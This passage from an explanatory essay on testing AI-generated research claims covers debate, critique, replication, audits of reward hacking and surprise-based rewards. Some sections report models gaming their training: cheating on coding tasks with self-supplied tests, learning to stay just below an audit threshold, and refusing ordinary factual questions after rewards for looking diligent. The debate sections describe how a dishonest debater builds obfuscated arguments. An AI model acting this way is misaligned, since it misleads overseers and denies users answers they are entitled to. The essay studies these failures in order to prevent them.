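Debate had mixed results when weaker models were the judges. When the researchers gave the models no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from debate than people did.

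Carro and colleagues then had panels of model judges discuss the debates they had read. Discussion among copies of one model did not automatically favor the right answer. In three-member panels of the same model, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with lone correct judges giving up the right answer 18.7% of the time and lone incorrect judges switching to it 25.8% of the time. The reversal is statistically solid only for panels of seven. The participants were judges, not trained debaters, and the researchers had planted the false beliefs through instructions, which may have made some judges stick to them.

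### Mistakes that nobody can find

All these debates were short. A long argument needs a different procedure, because the judge can't check every step. The author divides the argument into parts, the critic picks the part it disputes, the author divides that part, and so on until what remains is simple enough for the judge to check. If every division halves the argument, ten rounds reduce about 1,000 steps to one. But at each division the critic has to know which half contains the mistake.

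Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), showed that a dishonest author can prevent this by making an argument whose mistake neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found those numbers. A dishonest author who wants to deny that it has any smaller prime factors picks a number $X$ and argues:

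1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above $X$.
3. Therefore it has none.

At least one of the first two statements is false. The critic can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and no one has the computing power to find them. So the critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic can also say about an honest proof.

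Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. For every question they studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind that looked like an honest one. The debater keeps adding statements that sound relevant and would each have about a 50% chance of being true even if the overall answer is wrong. After ten such statements, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,000. Both debaters know that the argument fails, but they can give each individual statement only about a 50% chance of being true.

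Random checking helps little. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees ten correct steps and a critic who claims there is a mistake elsewhere, which is also what the judge would see if the argument were sound. A judge who trusts such arguments will reward false claims, and one who distrusts them will reject true claims that need a long defence.

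Insight claims can easily take this form. An AI system might support its claim about dropouts with 3,000 lines of code that clean the records, merge them and fit a model. A critic that has seen data from other schools, for instance, may have good reason to think the result is wrong without knowing which line is responsible. Replication has a considerable advantage over critique here, because it would expose the false result without anyone having to find the faulty line.

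#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a procedure in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. They call the author Alice and the critic Bob:

1. Alice breaks her claim into parts.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, given that the earlier parts are.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or right.
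4. That part becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process.

In round $k$, the judge checks whether Bob's estimates for the parts fit his earlier estimate for the whole. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains an amount proportional to $g^k$. If she predicted wrongly, she loses that amount, and if she said his estimate was right, she scores zero. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining statement is true. Bob's total is the negative of Alice's. The constant $g$ is greater than 2, so a later round outweighs all the rounds before it combined. With $g = 3$, the first four rounds are worth 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the first three add up to 39.

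Suppose Alice makes a false claim with four parts, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of zero. He gives the first part 3/4, the second 2/3 if the first is true, the third 1/2 if the first two are, and the fourth 0 if the other three are. These multiply to zero, which matches his estimate for the whole claim, and he has not had to say where the mistake is. Alice knows no more than he does, so she has no reliable way to profit from correcting him. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob can find suitable estimates with computing power similar to Alice's, and that her expected reward for lying is then close to zero. She can secure a positive reward by telling the truth, provided that her argument is stable.

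An argument is stable if tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change its conclusion. A proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps to be right is very unstable. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 90% chance. At 99.9% per step, the chance falls to 37%. Bob could therefore reject a sound proof by lowering each estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and Alice could never show that any one estimate was clearly wrong. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence is much more stable, because it can survive the loss of a few. Claim 4 would be easier to defend if separate schools had found the same pattern and a catch-up lesson had reduced dropouts.

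Without stability, the procedure still discourages lies, but true claims may go unrewarded. Beth Barnes praises the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but for this reason she says it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original problem was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she points out that it was always possible to reward neither. She thinks the new procedure doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed with her comment. Nobody has measured how many of the things an AI system knows have a stable argument that people can follow.

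*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the one attempt to train models this way, using models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long passages. The critic's estimates didn't reliably improve, and the author model hardly changed. Guan and Hou conclude that training doesn't find the honest strategy that the theory predicts. But their models struggled even to break a claim into relevant parts, and Guan and Hou never tested deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the theory remains untested in practice.

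### What critics catch and what they miss

Critics are most useful against mistakes and omissions that a reader could recognise but would not think to look for. If an author searches the school's 100 irrelevant facts and reports the one that fits, a critic with the same records can mention the other 99. If the author reports only the month in which the pattern held, the critic can report the rest of the year. The scorer could also let either side query the data and confirm the resulting number for the judge, much as quotations were certified in the short-story debates. Fewer disputes would then depend on who wrote better.

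A critic can also propose a rival cause that none of the observational tests would reveal, which is the most that critique can do with claim 3. The judge can't establish from the records that supervision is the true cause, but can rule that the author hasn't shown that morning study is. By the same standard, the judge would also reject claim 4 until somebody tried the catch-up lesson.

An empty explanation can survive critique if the critic wins only by showing that a claim is false. No pupil's record contradicts claim 1, for example, so the critic could not defeat it. The rules should therefore also let the critic win by showing that a claim rules nothing out. Barnes and Christiano developed a form of cross-examination that could help. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the scorer saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can question the copy later. A critic could ask several copies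 of claim 1's author which of 20 pupils had matching rhythm and readiness. If the copies gave different lists, the judge would see that the claim had no definite meaning.

Critique cannot reveal a mistake that the author, critic and judge all share. If all three learned from the same articles praising morning study, the critic may never mention supervision. A critic from another developer should help, but prover-estimator debate requires the critic to know what the author knows. In the discussion of that procedure, Irving explains that an author with better knowledge could hide mistakes the critic has no way to suspect, and that the simplest way to match their knowledge is to use the same model for both. A developer might use two critics, one that is the same model as the author and one from another developer.

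Judges can also share a bias unrelated to the debaters. Irving concedes that people like to be optimistic about whether new AI safety schemes will work, and a critic of such a scheme may lose for that reason alone.

Some true claims are hard to defend to any judge. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even though they couldn't write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A teacher with 20 years' experience may be right that session two is the one that matters, but have little to offer a judge beyond that experience. If she is right, her claim would still score well on prediction gain or in a replication, because neither depends on how well she argues.

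### What critique costs

When models fill every role, critique takes little enough time and compute to use in training. It adds one short text to each of the author's answers, and the judge needs no new data. Critique can also score claims that will never have a checkable outcome, such as why a war broke out when it did, but there is no way to find out how often the judge is wrong about those claims.

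Training an author and a critic together is slower and more delicate than training with a judge alone. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the author, so accuracy took longer to peak. The roles may also interfere with each other when one model plays both, but using separate models would double the memory needed. The researchers also needed some trial and error to find a length limit that stopped the critic from dominating.

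Human judges are much more expensive, and Michael expects debate to need as much investment in human feedback as developers now make in ordinary ratings. Carro and colleagues' debates run to about 600 words. If a person takes three minutes to read one and earns \$15 an hour, each verdict costs 75 cents. Judging all 470,000 pieces of reasoning from Zhu and colleagues' training on gambles would then cost about \$350,000.

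Barnes argues that experiments with human judges should aim for very reliable answers, not just a significant improvement over a baseline. She would use better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, which would make each verdict even more expensive.

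## Comparing and combining the four tests

Critique costs cents and replication can take years, so a developer needs to know how much each test adds to the others. We can get a first answer from the four claims about the online course.

| Claim | Prediction gain | Description length | Replication | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rhythm and readiness | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on design |
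| 2. Active in week nine | Depends on design | Depends on design | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Morning study | Passes | Passes | Depends on design | Depends on design |
| 4. Missing session two | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on design |

Claim 1 passes the critique test if the critic can win only by proving a claim false. It fails the other tests because nobody can derive a forecast from it.

Claim 2 passes the first two tests only if the baseline leaves out the week-nine register. Suppose 600 pupils are active in week nine and 570 of them finish, while 30 of the other 400 finish. If the baseline is the overall completion rate, the claim shortens the record of outcomes by about 645 bits, three times as much as claim 4 does. Replication and critique have no baseline, so obvious truths pass both tests.

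Claim 3 fails only if it is tested by an intervention or reviewed by a critic who thinks of parental supervision. A judge strict enough to reject claim 3 on that objection would also reject claim 4, the only claim that is both true and useful, so only an intervention can distinguish claim 3 from claim 4.

The prediction and description-length columns are identical because both tests score forecasts of the same outcomes. The description-length test only adds a penalty for longer wording, so passing both tests is only slightly better evidence than passing one. A replication that only observes pupils also fails to account for supervision, so claim 3 can pass all three tests despite the same error in each.

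The tests differ more in what they require. Figures marked as estimates are rough calculations, not measurements.

| Test | Ground truth | New data | Human time | Delay | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Outcomes of the test cases | Cases the author has not seen | 13 minutes per prediction in *ALMANACS*; almost none with model raters | Minutes if the outcomes exist; ten weeks for a new course | Leaking answers or writing for one rater's quirks |
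| Description length | Outcomes of the test cases | Cases the author has not seen | Almost none with a model forecaster; 17 hours for people to forecast 1,000 pupils (estimate) | Same as for prediction gain | Choosing a language in which the claim is short |
| Replication | Result of a new study | A new sample or intervention | 780 participants for a typical SCORE effect (estimate) | Up to an hour for Falck and colleagues' small computing experiments; seven years from SCORE's start to its main results | Submitting many claims, or colluding with the replicator |
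| Critique | None | None | None with model judges; three minutes per human verdict (estimate) | Seconds or minutes with models (estimate) | Persuading the judge |

### Cheap tests first

Because the tests take different amounts of effort, it makes sense to put every claim through critique first, test the survivors by prediction with held-out cases, and have replicators test a sample of what remains. Critique should also come first because it can improve the later tests. A critic of claim 1 can force its author to say how to measure readiness before anyone sees an outcome. If the critic of claim 3 mentions parents, the replicator knows to assign log-in times at random instead of observing another cohort.

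For this reason, the first judge should reject claims that rule nothing out and pass other objections on to the next stage. Rejecting every claim that has a possible rival explanation would discard claim 4.

Two inexpensive filters can greatly raise the share of true findings in the earlier example, where 160 of 400 reported findings were true. If critique again passes 80% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones, 128 true and 48 false findings remain. If the prediction test has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to those of critique, about 102 true and 10 false findings remain. About 91% of the remaining findings are then true, the same share as after one clean replication. The filters also reject about 58 true findings, so the developer should replicate some rejected claims to estimate how many true ones are being lost.

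### When two tests make the same mistakes

That result depends on the errors being unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds for language models that judge which of two answers is better. They summarise a panel of $n$ judges by the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

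Here $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For the main panel of five small open models with two prompts each, $\bar\rho$ was 0.21, so the ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their $\bar\rho$ was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

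Suppose the two filters in the example had that correlation. A finding that fools one filter then has a better chance of fooling the other. The probability that a false finding passes both is

$$0.2^2 + 0.56 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.13$$

instead of 0.04. About 117 true findings and 31 false ones survive, so 79% of the survivors are true. Critique alone had already reached 73%, which means the second test adds 6 percentage points when it could have added 18.

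A developer who uses one model family as both rater and judge should expect something like this. The model may overlook the same rival cause in both roles, or find a familiar idea easy both to apply and to accept. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate weaker models, especially related ones, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher. That advantage didn't grow during training, though the models in the study had only one or two billion parameters.

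Using another company's model may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors correlated at about 0.42 between strong models from different providers and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a strong model and a small open one was only 0.07, but adding judges with more independent errors helps little if those judges are often wrong. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges on the same questions.

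These results also weaken the case for screening with a low-compute judge before using a high-compute one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that such cascades gained little, because the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a lower-compute judge. A low-compute filter is most useful before a test that makes errors for different reasons. Prediction on held-out cases is largely such a test, even with a related model as the rater, because the outcomes determine the score. Claim 3 is an exception because its outcomes are misleading.

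### How large a penalty would have to be

Replication escapes most of these shared errors, but only a sample of claims will get one. Suppose the developer pays a reward $R$ for every claim that survives the cheap tests and takes away a penalty $P$ if a claim later fails to replicate. Let $q$ be the share of claims replicated and $d$ the chance that a replication exposes a false one. A false claim then earns an average of

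$$(1-qd)R - qdP$$

so bluffing, in the sense of submitting claims that are probably false, stops paying only when

$$\frac{P}{R} > \frac{1-qd}{qd}$$

If the developer replicates 10% of claims and catches a false one 90% of the time, $qd$ is 0.09 and the penalty must be more than about ten times the reward. The multiple rises to 110 if the developer replicates 1% of claims and falls to 1.2 at 50%. Better filters let fewer bluffs through, but they don't change the ratio, because a bluff that gets through still earns the same amount.

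Penalties of that size also affect honest authors. If replications have 80% power, a true claim still earns 0.78 of the reward on average at a penalty of ten. At a penalty of 20, which would leave some margin against bluffing, a true claim earns 0.58 on average and a false one loses 0.89. An author then gains on average only from claims that are at least 61% likely to be true, so authors would not submit an idea with a one-in-three chance of being true, even if it was worth testing.

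#### Whether training can deliver it

A person can read the penalty schedule and be deterred by it. Training changes a model only through the outputs that it actually samples and scores, and common algorithms rescale those scores first. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces each one by its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

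where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A huge penalty also makes $\sigma$ huge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that in a group of $K$ answers the advantage can never fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, which is −3.75 for 16 answers.

This limit makes the tenfold penalty fail in some groups. Suppose one of 16 answers is a bluff that earns the reward and the others earn nothing. The bluff's advantage is +3.75 if nobody catches it and −3.75 if somebody does, whether the penalty is ten or ten thousand. With a 9% chance of being caught, its average advantage is about +3.1, so training makes the bluff more likely. To make it less likely, the developer would have to catch it more than half the time. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$ removes the limit, but then a few enormous penalties dominate the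 updates, and other safeguards in the training software, such as limits on the size of an update, may reduce the effect of those penalties anyway.

Experiments also support frequent, mild checks. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of outputs, replaced the original reward for those outputs with a better one, and penalised any amount by which the original had been too high. With the expected penalty held constant, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the trained model's win rate by about four percentage points, while rare, severe audits were barely better than no audits. More audits also make the rewards more accurate, so deterrence may not explain the whole difference. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested audits on a toy task of replacing digits, where the basic check looked only at the last two digits. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers produced 95.2% correct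 answers, compared with 97.2% from auditing all of them.

The choice of which claims to audit also matters. Li and colleagues trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test. Training reinforces a cheat most strongly when few other answers to the same problem pass. With 16 answers, a cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass and 0.97 if eight pass. They therefore audited passing answers from the problems with the fewest passes first, checking up to a third of all passes and applying a modest penalty for cheating. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps. Auditing passes at random with the same penalty and budget rule left cheating at 46–56% of outputs and used about twice as many checks.

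For insight claims, the equivalent would be to start by replicating those for which only one or two of a model's many drafts passed the tests that take less work. Wang and colleagues found no advantage in targeting, but they used a different criterion, disagreement between two reward models. They also saw early signs that the trained model was learning to stay just below the audit threshold. It seems sensible to choose part of the sample at random.

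#### Paying only for checked claims

The ten-to-one ratio arises because unchecked claims earn the full reward. An alternative comes from peer grading, in which students mark one another's essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a scheme that compares a few of a student's marks with a teaching assistant's and gives a constant reward for the rest. The student gains nothing from careless marks that nobody checks.

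For claims, this means giving an unreplicated claim the same reward as no claim. A false claim then earns $0.1 \times (0.1R - 0.9P)$ on average, which is negative when the penalty $P$ exceeds a ninth of the reward $R$. The scheme also still works after GRPO rescales rewards within the group of 16, because a false claim that gets replicated fails nine times out of ten. Its drawback is that the model learns nothing from the nine claims in ten that aren't replicated. A developer could recover much of this lost training signal by rewarding measured prediction gain on every claim and adding the replication reward when a result exists.

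The result still has to arrive in time to train the model. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, stores each forecast with its date and fills in the reward when the event resolves. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on outcomes that resolve later substantially improves accuracy and calibration. The delay is therefore manageable for news events, but not for replications that finish after the model is no longer in use.

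### The pull toward safe claims

Any reward that depends on outcomes favours claims whose outcomes are easy to observe, arrive soon and are nearly certain. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) give an idea of what a system can produce under that incentive. They ran five research agents on 40 datasets and had a model score each claim from 1 to 5, separately for how well the analysis supported it and how much it added to a first look at the data. The model's scores agreed reasonably well with those of two specialists.

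OpenEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites an analysis program to raise its score, had the best-supported claims (4.78) and the least valuable ones (1.44). Of its 351 claims, 74 only reported details such as which data were available or how the files were formatted, and about two-thirds of the rest were simple associations or summaries. This happened even though the judge that scored its programs was supposed to reward non-trivial claims. Chen and colleagues' own agent scored 3.76 for support and 3.09 for value. Giving it rival hypotheses to compare had raised its value score but lowered its support score.

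Ratings can similarly lead models to avoid answering. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one reward model gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent. Models trained on it left 67% or 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, up from 10% and 21% before training. They typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

#### Paying for surprise

One reply is to pay more for claims that turn out true when people expected otherwise. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that searches a dataset for hypotheses and uses surprise as its reward. A language model says several times whether a hypothesis is true, then sees the result of a test on the data and answers again. The answers give a probability distribution for its belief $\theta$ before and after, and the reward is based on the distance between them:

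$$\text{surprise} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{result}) \,\|\, P(\theta)\big)$$

A hypothesis counts as a surprise only if the average belief crosses 50%. Suppose two in ten of the model's answers support claim 4 before the test and nine in ten support it afterwards. The method pools both sets of answers, so the average belief rises from 25% to 55% and the surprise is about 3.5 bits. Claim 2 would score zero because most of the model's answers supported it from the start.

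Of the hypotheses the search found with this reward, 67% also surprised people with advanced science degrees. When the search used the model's own ratings of surprise, interest or usefulness instead, only 11% to 21% did. People found about three-quarters of the hypotheses interesting whichever reward the search used, which is another sign that ratings of interest distinguish poorly between hypotheses.

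However, the system asked for the model's prior belief each time without taking account of earlier findings in the search. In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model related earlier findings first, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Specialists in neuroscience and social science judged that 13 of 44 surprises in one field and 8 of 32 in the other could have been predicted from earlier findings. Using the updated beliefs as the reward didn't improve the search by itself. The number of real surprises rose, by about 31%, only when the researchers also filtered out hypotheses that earlier findings had made predictable and favoured ones unlike those already tested.

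A more serious defect for an insight reward is that refuted ideas can score highly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis, from a dataset on hurricanes, that property damage is greatest for storms with very masculine or very feminine names. The model's agreement with it fell from 0.73 to 0.26 once it was given the data, and this rejected hypothesis got more than twice the surprise score of the others they list. A system trained on that reward could earn high scores by inventing plausible falsehoods and refuting them.

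The logarithmic score avoids this if independent forecasters supply the baseline and the author has to state a probability. Suppose forecasters give a bold claim a 10% chance and its author gives it 30%. If 30% is right, the author gains 0.22 bits on average, even though such claims are false 70% of the time. An author who correctly gives 99% to a safe claim that forecasters put at 95% gains 0.036 bits on average, about a sixth as much. Exaggerating lowers the score, and an author who called the bold claim 90% likely would lose 1.27 bits on average. Stating a probability also removes the earlier problem with large penalties, because an author who thinks an idea has a one-in-three chance of being right can say so. The logarithmic score still can't assess claims that never get an outcome.

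#### Longer horizons and a share for people

A second reply is to hold back part of the reward until later results arrive. This helps with claims that look good at first and fail after a year, but in some fields results take too long to arrive. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of \$2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market and note that clinical validation can take a decade. They expect fields where computers can check results to advance faster than others, and a reward with a deadline would widen that gap. Simulations can replace some experiments, but Tomašev and colleagues recommend them only as filters, because AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them earn the reward without achieving its purpose.

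The third reply is to reserve a fixed share of the budget for claims that people judge worthwhile, whatever their outcomes. This brings back the weakness of ratings, and training a system on both rewards would push it toward whichever was easier to earn. Human judgment is safer for choosing among finished claims than for training. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned reward after training. This effect did not appear when the same reward model was used only to choose the best of up to 256 answers from the untrained model. A panel that picks ten speculative claims a year to publish or fund would put little pressure on the system to produce claims that appeal to the panel.

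### Insights with no outcome to observe

Mathematics has a better check on truth than any of the four tests. A proof assistant, such as Lean, verifies every step of a formal proof, and Ding and colleagues describe formal theorem proving as the purest case of a system whose output a machine can check. A correct theorem may still be dull, but two of the tests can be adapted to measure the insight behind it. A lemma that shortens the proofs of many other theorems reduces their total description length. And if an idea explains why a theorem holds, people who have read it should be better at telling which related statements are true. The held-out cases would be statements the readers haven't seen, and the proof assistant would supply the answers.

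Conceptual insights are harder to score. No experiment could show that the distinction between reproduction and replication is false, for example, but the distinction is useful because it helps people avoid mistakes such as treating a rerun of old data as new evidence. A scorer could teach it to one group of readers and test whether they judge new studies more accurately than a group that wasn't taught it. This works only if those judgments can be checked independently. Other conceptual insights, such as whether two definitions of fairness rest on the same idea, may not affect any judgment that can be checked.

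Prediction can be the wrong test for moral insights. Suppose someone argues that the school should give its tutors to the pupils who would gain most rather than to those most likely to drop out. The school can test the factual part by measuring how much pupils gain from a tutor. But if the scorer then asks whether the argument helps readers predict what most people think is right, the score measures how common the view is. An argument against slavery would have scored poorly in 1700, because it would have done little to help readers predict most people's verdicts.

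Critique is the only one of the four tests that still applies to the moral part. An opponent can expose a contradiction, a hidden premise or a case that the author would find unacceptable. But adding judges who are paid more when they agree doesn't make up for the missing outcomes. Gao and colleagues prove that no general scheme based only on the judges' reports can guarantee that honest, careful judgment earns the most, because judges can coordinate on something irrelevant that is easy to judge, such as an essay's length. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures the value of such schemes by the amount of checking against the truth that would be equally useful, but a moral claim has no agreed truth to check against. A developer can still use critique to improve moral arguments before people read them. Training a model to win those arguments would reward persuasion, with no later event to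 correct it.
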